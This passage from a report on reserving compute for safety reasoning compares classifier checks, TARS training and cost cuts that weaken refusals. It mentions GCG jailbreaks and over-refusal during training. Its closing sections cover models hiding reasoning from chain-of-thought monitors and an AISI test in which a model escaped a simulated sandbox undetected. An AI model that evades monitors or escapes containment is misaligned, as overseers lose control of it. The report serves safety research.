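The token price also leaves out delay. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 735-token check adds more than seven seconds. If each second of waiting costs the user a tenth of a cent, the best reservation falls to about 235 tokens. Waiting does much more harm in an emergency. *MortalMATH* (2026) tested models on maths questions from users who were also in danger, such as one whose parachute had failed. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to reply, and any safety warning at the end of the answer came too late to be much use. A developer should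 exempt urgent requests from a long check, or have the model give the critical information first.

The loss H is the hardest number to estimate. If a harmful answer cost $2,000 instead of $200, the best reservation would be about 2,400 tokens. For a rare catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, both h and H are close to guesses, so the formula can give almost any amount. The formula is more useful for fraud, harassment and other common harms, where a company can count incidents and estimate their cost.

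### Giving risky requests more

Adaptive spending can be much cheaper than a floor, even if the system that judges risk is imperfect. Suppose a safety classifier screens the million requests from the main example and flags 18,000 of them. The flagged group contains 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so h is 5%. Among the other 982,000, h is about 0.01%. The developer spends 3,560 safety tokens on each flagged request and none on the rest. The total cost is about $2,800, compared with $14,570 for a 735-token floor on every request.

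That total excludes screening, which could cost up to about 1.2 cents per request before the advantage disappeared. Russell and Subramanian (1995) caution in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that working out how much to deliberate can itself take a very large amount of compute. This is less of a problem for safety screening, since the linear probes Anthropic uses add almost no compute.

A poor classifier would still help. If it flagged 10,000 requests and caught only 500 of the harmful ones, the total would be about $10,400. In this example, the classifier would have to miss roughly 70% of the harmful requests before the uniform floor became cheaper. The same logic applies outside safety. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that settles easy questions early and saves its compute for hard ones.

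### Training a model to divide its own thinking

The answering model can also learn to decide how much thought a request needs. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). The researchers applied it to a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method relies on three design choices.

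The model first imitated about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues kept this stage short so that the model would still try varied approaches during reinforcement learning. Heavier training at this stage led to worse results later.

The reinforcement learning used 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some harmless, and some harmless but alarming. When the researchers used only harmful prompts, the model learned to refuse everything, which earned nearly the maximum reward. Its responses shrank to about 350 tokens, and it refused harmless requests too. Adding the alarming but harmless prompts reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe.

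On harmful prompts, Kim and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that a moderation system judged safe, and on harmless prompts for helpful answers. They found that these separate rewards gave developers a wider choice between caution and helpfulness than a single reward for both.

The researchers compared TARS with three other methods that used the same prompts and a similar amount of training compute. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Both the reasoning and the reinforcement learning contributed to this result. The small TARS model also balanced the two better than Llama-3.1-8B and than two larger models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content.

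The trained model's thinking varied in length by topic, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, 306 on crimes, 372 on potentially inappropriate subjects and 457 on advice that it might not be qualified to give. When a user asked how to remove a driver-assistance system from a car, for example, its thinking covered the law, the need for a professional and the user's possible reasons.

This adaptation is fairly modest. The longest average is only about 60% above the shortest, whereas the best amounts in the invented example range from zero to 3,560 tokens. The extra length may also come from planning the answers. Answers to the advice questions were almost four times as long as answers to the hate-speech requests, so the model was probably helping more often, which takes more planning.

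Some of the benefit seems to come from the training rather than from the reasoning tokens. Kim and colleagues found that, before any reasoning began, the internal representations of attacks and harmless prompts were further apart in the TARS model than in a model trained with the same rewards but no reasoning. The measurement is rough, but the result fits the evidence from Princeton that much of a refusal decision forms before the model starts reasoning.

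TARS doesn't guarantee that any thinking takes place. Kim and colleagues attacked the start of the model's reasoning with GCG, a method that uses a model's internals to find a string of text that makes it comply. Only 69% of the responses still contained a completed thinking stage. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the thinking stage was complete and 16% when it wasn't. Software that forces the model to finish its reasoning before it answers might close some of that gap, though they did not test this.

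### How short a check can be

Evidence from safety classifiers suggests that a useful check can be very short. For *Safety Through Reasoning*, NVIDIA researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether prompts and answers were harmful. Some versions learned from DeepSeek-R1's full explanations, which averaged about 300 tokens, and others from the same explanations cut to between one and ten sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

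| Training | Reasoning when in use | Standard safety tests | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | None | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One-sentence reasoning | About 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full reasoning | About 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Half with reasoning, half without | None | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half with reasoning, half without | Full | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, 15 tokens of reasoning worked as well as 300. Longer reasoning helped only with policies that the classifier had not seen in training, such as a ban on tax advice or a game in which slurs are allowed. Even with those policies, better training data could make up for shorter reasoning. After the researchers added conversations in which a model had to stay on an assigned topic, the version that reasoned in one sentence scored 0.876.

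The classifier trained in both modes did as well on the standard tests with its reasoning switched off as with it on. The classifier in *DT-Guard* (2026) learns from reasoning but never writes any in use. With 4 billion parameters, it outperforms several 8-billion-parameter rivals. Two other recent classifiers reason in internal states instead of words. *RealGuard* (2026) stops early on easy cases, and both it and the system in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) can produce a readable explanation on request. A rule that counts written thinking tokens would give all three systems little or no credit, however well they worked.

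These results may not transfer fully to an answering model, which often has to work out what a request means before it can judge it. But if a short check is enough, the floor can be smaller and is worth applying to many more requests. If attack success in the worked example halved every 50 tokens instead of every 500, the best reservation would fall from 735 tokens to about 240 at h = 0.1%, and rise from zero to about 74 at h = 0.01%.

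### The case for a guarantee

Adaptive allocation fails on requests that the classifier or the model misjudges, which is one reason to guarantee a minimum. Classifiers with F1 scores near 0.84 make many mistakes, and attackers will look for them. The missed requests may also be unusually harmful, because people who intend serious harm have more reason to disguise their requests. If each of the 100 harmful requests that escaped the flag would cause a loss of $2,000, the best amount for the unflagged group would rise from zero to about 750 tokens, the same as the original floor.

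The model can also misjudge when to stop thinking. A system that looks only one step ahead may stop because another sentence of thought isn't worth the compute, even when three more sentences would change its decision. Hay and colleagues show that such systems tend to stop too early, and Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the one-step assumption doesn't hold in general. An attacker can also persuade a model to think less. Reserving a minimum amount of compute for considering harms protects against both problems.

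One objection to a floor is that it helps only if the answering model notices what the classifier missed, and the same disguise may fool both. The money might be better spent on the classifier. A developer can estimate how many requests the classifier misses by giving a random 1% of unflagged requests the full 3,560-token check, which would cost about $350 per million requests. But that sample would contain, on average, only one of the 100 missed requests. A service with a million requests a day would need at least a month to get a useful estimate, and a small floor offers some protection in the meantime.

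Commercial pressure is another reason to set a minimum, because the company that pays for the tokens bears only part of the harm. If a company bore only $20 of the $200 loss in the worked example, its best choice for itself would be to reserve no tokens instead of 735. It could make that choice without bad faith, simply by minimising the costs it can see. A public commitment to a minimum makes the cut harder to justify.

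A company could instead commit to a result, such as a maximum attack success rate and a maximum over-refusal rate on an agreed set of tests. That would resist the same pressure and let engineers use whichever method takes the least compute, including one that needs no thinking tokens. This seems the better promise where good tests exist. Good tests often don't exist for new kinds of attack, and in those cases a minimum amount of deliberation may be the only thing a company can promise.

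A floor is also easier to audit than an adaptive system. An auditor can check whether every request received at least 200 safety tokens, but to judge an adaptive system, they must examine its classifier, its thresholds and the traffic it handles. However, counting tokens doesn't show whether they affected the answer. An auditor would learn more by rerunning a sample of requests without the safety tokens and counting how many answers changed.

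### The case against a guarantee

The most obvious objection is waste. In the worked example, a 735-token floor costs $7,350 per million requests, and all but about $7 of that is spent on harmless ones. This is a good argument against a large floor, but it is weak against a small one, because a 50-token check would cost only $500 per million requests at the same price, or a twentieth of a cent per request.

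Over-refusal is a more serious problem, because even a check that uses little compute can make the model refuse harmless requests, as some of the methods Ri and colleagues tested did. But checks don't always have this effect. Extended thinking reduced both kinds of error in Claude Opus 4.6, and Kim and colleagues reduced unnecessary refusals by training on alarming but harmless prompts. A developer should drop the check if over-refusal rises noticeably.

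The last objection is that a model can fill a quota with empty text. Those tokens can't change the decision, which makes them irrelevant in the sense used in Russell's Othello program.

A developer can avoid much of this by requiring the model to record a verdict instead of reasoning for a set number of tokens. The software would hold back the answer until the model had recorded whether to help fully, help in part or refuse, and the model could stop deliberating as soon as it had decided. The model could still record a verdict without much thought, but the developer could test whether the verdicts were right, which is impossible with a token count.

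Such a check also works well with adaptive spending. In the example with the better classifier, the flagged requests would still get about 3,560 tokens each, and a 50-token verdict on each of the other 982,000 requests would add about $490. The check would be worth that cost if it reduced attack success on the 100 missed requests from 10% to about 7.5%, but only if it caused almost no extra refusals. If a wrong refusal costs $1, one more for every 2,000 harmless requests would double the cost of the check.

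## Keeping cost cuts from removing safety reasoning

A developer can reserve a sensible amount of compute for considering harms and still lose most of the benefit to later cost cuts, even if nobody decides to remove the safety reasoning. An engineer might shorten the model's reasoning or reduce the memory it uses, check that it still solves maths and coding problems, and release it. Those problems contain nothing harmful, so the scores can stay the same while the model gets worse at refusing harmful requests.

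### Four kinds of saving

The table shows how four common savings would affect a guaranteed 50-token harm check.

| Saving | Who usually makes it | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Training for shorter thinking | The developer | The model may learn to skip it or fill it with stock phrases |
| Lower effort setting | The customer | It survives if software enforces it, but the model may understand less of the request by then |
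| Router that picks a cheaper model | The developer or a reseller | 50 tokens remain, from a model that may reason less well |
| Less computation per token | Whoever runs the model | 50 tokens remain, but each may do less |

Neither a floor nor a share protects against a cheaper model or cheaper tokens, because the number of tokens stays the same.

Routers also make test results misleading. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against a company's main model and 6% against its cheaper one, and a router sends 80% of requests to the cheaper model. The average success rate is 5.2%, but a company that tests only the main model will report 2%. Attackers could raise the true rate towards 6% by writing harmful requests that look simple.

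### What a length penalty rewards

Developers often shorten a model's thinking by subtracting a small amount from its training reward for every token. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, ran a simple version of this as a comparison for their own method. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on maths problems, using this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.005 × tokens

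Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After 50 training steps, the average response to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the shorter responses raised it more than the lost accuracy lowered it.

Xie and colleagues did not measure safety. What follows is a derivation from their reward, and no experiment has confirmed it.

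Suppose a model spends 40 tokens on each request considering whether its answer could cause harm. At a penalty of 0.005 per token, this check lowers the reward by 0.2, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. On a harmless maths problem, the check doesn't raise that chance, so a model that drops it always scores 0.2 more. If every training problem is harmless, keeping the check never increases the reward.

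A smaller penalty may not help much. Xie and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and compares them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. If every answer in the group is correct, only length separates them:

score = (average length − length) / spread of lengths

The 0.005 cancels out, so a penalty a hundred times smaller would favour the shorter answers to that problem just as strongly. In some other runs, Xie and colleagues discarded groups whose answers all had the same accuracy, which would remove this effect.

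Now add harmful prompts to the training, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Let g be the amount by which the check raises the chance of a safe answer, and q the chance that a request is harmful, judging by what the model can tell before the check. If the check makes no difference on harmless requests, keeping it pays when:

q × g > 0.2

If the model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, q is the harmful share of the training mix. With g at 0.5, that share would have to exceed 40% for the model to keep the check. At a more realistic 10%, q × g is 0.05, and the model learns to drop the check everywhere. If the model can tell the prompts apart perfectly, q is 1 on the harmful ones and 0 on the rest, so it learns to run the check only on those that are harmful. An ordinary training mix therefore preserves the check only if it includes harmful prompts and the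 model can recognise them.

Even then, the model skips the check on a disguised request that looks only 10% likely to be harmful, although disguised requests may need it most. And if the model already answers 95% of the harmful training prompts safely, g can't exceed 0.05, so it learns to drop the check even on obvious cases. It would still do well on those prompts but might be less prepared for new attacks.

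The penalty also puts an implicit price on safety. At $10 per million tokens, one token costs a thousandth of a cent. If the penalty per token is 0.005 of the reward for a safe answer, a safe answer is worth 200 tokens, or a fifth of a cent, whereas a harmful answer cost $200 in the worked example for setting a floor. A developer could correct this by giving safe answers a much larger reward, or by excluding a marked safety stage from the length count and capping that stage so that the model can't avoid the penalty by doing its maths there.

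### Shorter chains, different results

Shorter thinking doesn't always make a model less safe. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after various kinds of chain-of-thought compression, which makes a model reason in fewer tokens. The study measured safety with HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful prompts, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use tools to carry out harmful tasks.

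The researchers tested more methods on Qwen3-8B than on any other model. L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model meet an exact length or stay within a maximum. TokenSkip removes less important tokens from the chain of thought. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter. The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the system prompt.

| Method | Average length on HarmBench | Safe answers on HarmBench | Harmful agent tasks completed |
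|---|---|---|---|
| None | 682 tokens | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1, exact length | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| L1, maximum length | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| DPO | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% |

L1 caused the clearest loss, reducing safe answers by about 10 percentage points. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two rates is a little over three points, so that drop is unlikely to be chance. The three- and four-point falls for TokenSkip and DPO could easily be chance. The changes on agent tasks could be too, since there are only 176 of them, all variations on 44 behaviours.

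TokenSkip produced slightly shorter outputs than L1 but lost much less safety, so length alone can't explain the loss. The instruction to be concise made responses to harmful prompts longer.

Results on other models were just as uneven. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with L1 left its rate of safe answers about the same, though that rate had been only 21.5%. But its score fell from 51.0% to 34.6% on a test of whether it reports that a question has no answer in the text provided. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, one way of merging its parameters with another model's cut the average length from 1,378 tokens to 224 and raised the rate of safe answers from 71.5% to 75.2%. Three other ways of merging lowered the rate to between 62.0% and 64.5%. DPO raised it to 82.2%, though the study didn't measure over-refusal.

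Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses. Compression training may overwrite the parameters that hold a model's safety training. The chain of thought may also act as a "deliberation buffer" where the model can reconsider a harmful answer, and shortening the chain may remove that buffer. The researchers did not test the buffer explanation, which would support reserving compute for considering harms. The merged model that became safer while using a sixth of the tokens is some evidence against a simple version of it.

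Systems that adjust a model's thinking budget can make it less safe. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two such systems on the StrongREJECT benchmark. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 21.3% with Plan-and-Budget and from 38.7% to 89.8% with ARM. Li and Harris did not isolate the cause of either rise, so the increases may not come from the budget itself.

### Quantization, pruning and smaller caches

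Other techniques reduce the resources needed to generate each token without shortening the chain. Quantization stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, and pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least. Cache compression discards some of the stored information about earlier tokens that the model would normally use to generate later ones.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, applied two versions of each technique to three open reasoning models. They attacked the models with 50 prompts for each of two kinds of jailbreak, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers on a six-point scale. The table gives the average rating for H-CoT, a jailbreak aimed at the model's reasoning, followed by the model's score on a hard maths test. Each figure for a compressed model is the average of the technique's two versions.

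| Technique | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92; maths 47% | 3.18; maths 75% | 3.46; maths 67% |
| Quantization | 3.11; maths 37% | 3.10; maths 47% | 3.48; maths 63% |
| Pruning | 2.86; maths 38% | 3.13; maths 68% | 3.59; maths 72% |
| Cache compression | 0.73; maths 20% | 1.41; maths 50% | 2.72; maths 48% |

Models seem far safer with cache compression mostly because they tried to help the attacker but produced something too broken to be useful. Refusals fell, while failed attempts rose sharply. A company shouldn't rely on this kind of safety, because any later improvement in the model's abilities could remove it.

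Quantization and pruning had small effects by comparison. QwQ-32B's ratings mostly got slightly worse, but with only 50 prompts, most of these differences could be noise. The averages also don't show that two quantization methods, both using four bits per parameter, had opposite effects on the 8-billion-parameter model. One raised the harm rating from 2.92 to 3.54, and the other lowered it to 2.68. So a developer can't assume that quantization in general is safe and has to test the exact version it plans to run.

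### Skipping layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and some systems save computation by skipping layers for tokens that seem easy. Li and Harris studied two such systems, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers. They then built a third, SafeDepth, which uses the safety of complete answers to learn which layers to keep.

| Measure | All layers | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
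|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 70.4% | 65.7% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Coding (MBPP+) | 55.3% | 44.7% | 24.9% | 50.1% |
| Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Harmful answers to HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

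FlexiDepth lost less than two points on general knowledge and gained on a test of common sense, but its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose fivefold. Its maths and coding scores also fell, so a careful engineer would have noticed some damage, but would have had no reason from those scores to expect such a large loss of safety. Unnecessary refusals rose too, so the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

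SafeDepth repairs only part of the damage. It removed the extra refusals and more than halved FlexiDepth's failures on the human-written jailbreaks, but it still gave harmful answers about three times as often as the full model. Its advantage over DiffSkip on WildJailbreak is tiny and may be a single answer, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of 96 prompts.

Much of the loss in safety came from skipping layers while the model read the prompt. When Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers only during reading, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Restoring them only while the model wrote its answer lowered the rate to 36.4%. But with the layers restored only during reading, the model refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 7.2% when they were restored throughout.

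These results come from a chat model, and a reasoning model might recover during its chain of thought. If they also hold for reasoning models, guaranteed thinking tokens would not prevent all of the loss, because the model would start reasoning with a poorer understanding of the request.

The cuts did not always save computation, either. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth used 78% more computation per response than the full model, because it wrote long harmful answers where the full model wrote short refusals. It did save about 14% on maths problems, so a company that measured computation only on maths would have missed both the harm and the increase.

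### Why standard benchmarks miss the loss

Tests of maths, coding and knowledge rarely include requests that a model has reason to refuse, so removing its harm check doesn't lower its score on them.

A model can also recognise harm and fail to act on it. Li and Harris trained a probe to detect harmful requests from the model's internal state. The probe worked well by layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.946. But 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to harmful answers even though the signal of harm was present at layer 20. In a few cases, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. A knowledge test could show that the model still understands a request without revealing that it no longer refuses it.

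Safety tests can hide the loss too, if a developer combines safety with cost in a single number. Zeng and colleagues score each compressed model against its original as follows:

efficiency = (new safety / old safety)² × √(old length / new length)

A result above 1 counts as a net benefit. A trimmed version of QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe answers to 54.2% of harmful prompts, down from 64.2%, and its average length fell from 1,718 tokens to 847. Its efficiency is:

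(54.2 / 64.2)² × √(1,718 / 847) ≈ 1.02

By this measure, halving the length justifies a 10-point loss of safety. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend also reporting the change in safety on its own.

### Testing every cost cut

Zeng and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests after compression even when accuracy seems unchanged. The same rule makes sense for every saving in this section. A developer could apply it like this:

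1. Before changing anything, measure the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate at every effort setting on offer. Include every model the router can choose, in the compressed form that customers will actually get. The lowest setting isn't always the riskiest, since longer thinking makes some models less safe.
2. Set the largest acceptable rise in each rate in advance, and don't let better maths scores or lower costs offset it.
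3. Repeat the tests on the same prompts after each efficiency change, and again after combining several changes.
4. Sort the answers to harmful prompts into refusals, harmful answers and failed attempts. If harmful answers fall only because failed attempts rise, don't count that as an improvement.
5. After release, watch for requests on which the model thinks for an unusually short time.

A developer who suspects that the reasoning has become decorative can add the cut-and-resample test, which shows whether the thinking still changes the answers.

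The tests need far more prompts than most of the studies used. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time and a cost cut doubles the rate to 4%. The number of harmful prompts needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both apparent rises and apparent falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance of detecting it would be less than 40%. With 50 prompts, the developer would expect one successful attack before the change and two after it, which would be almost no evidence of a real change.

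Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new version fails on 3% of prompts that the old one handled and fixes 1% that it got wrong, about 780 prompts are enough. The developer won't know these rates in advance, so 1,140 is the safer choice.

To test each version at five effort settings on 1,140 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, the developer needs 11,400 answers. If the answers average 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, they cost about $230, plus grading. That is less than a busy service would spend on safety tokens in a day.

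But the absence of a significant rise doesn't prove that a change is safe, because a small test will rarely find one. A better rule is to approve a change only if the top of the 95% confidence interval for the rise is below the limit. Suppose the limit is two percentage points and both versions have a true rate of 2%. With 1,140 prompts, the interval would extend about 1.1 points either side of the measured difference, so the change would usually pass. With 100 prompts, it would extend nearly four points and the change would usually fail, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger test.

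Comparing two error rates at five settings also means making ten comparisons. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a false rise and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. The developer should repeat a failed comparison on fresh prompts before abandoning the change.

For step 5, software can flag a request for a second review if the model's thinking is shorter than it was for 99% of earlier requests of the same type and effort setting. On a service with a million requests a day, about 10,000 would be flagged, and a 400-token review of each would cost about $40 a day in total. If an update raises the flagged share from 1% to 3%, the developer should repeat the full tests. This rule won't catch attacks that distract a model into thinking for longer, or cuts that make each token cheaper without changing the length.

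### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Reading chains of thought to check that the model still considers harm is becoming a less reliable way for auditors to avoid some of this testing. AISI, the UK institute that tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that support monitorability are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

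One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Judging whether a request is harmful often takes a person far less than 40 minutes, so a model like this may be able to do it without writing anything.

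Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied what increases models' ability to reason without writing it down and their ability to control what the chain contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies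 for monitorability, but they expect reading the chain to become less effective as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

Earlier results were more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their chains of thought, and less control the longer they thought. If that still holds, shortening a chain could make it less trustworthy, though nobody seems to have tested whether cost cutting has this effect.

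Latent reasoning cuts costs by replacing written tokens with a smaller number of internal states. Xie and colleagues' main method does this for the more predictable parts of a chain. It cut a small model's written reasoning by 58.4% and lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that latent reasoning does not necessarily make a model impossible to monitor. In their tests, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals affected monitoring more than whether the reasoning was written, but outside auditors seldom have that access.

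A token quota is therefore even weaker evidence that a model has considered harms. The model may fill the quota after it has decided, or consider the harm without writing anything, and both become more likely as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows with four open models that even a chain of thought the model needs can mislead a reader.

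Shortening a model's reasoning can make it harder to monitor, but developers can partly reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. This training substantially restored monitorability in models that compression had made harder to read. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning could add such training afterwards and then check whether a monitor can still predict unsafe answers from the chain of thought.

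Monitoring only a model's actions is not yet a full substitute for reading its reasoning. In an AISI test described by 凤凰网科技, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, about 16% of Mythos 5.2's runs ended in an undetected escape.

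An auditor can verify that a model reserves compute for safety reasoning without relying on the content of its chain of thought. The auditor can check server logs to confirm that the safety stage ran on every request, and can rerun a sample of requests without that stage and compare the answers. If the chain of thought is hidden or latent, the developer would have to run this comparison or give the auditor enough access to do it.
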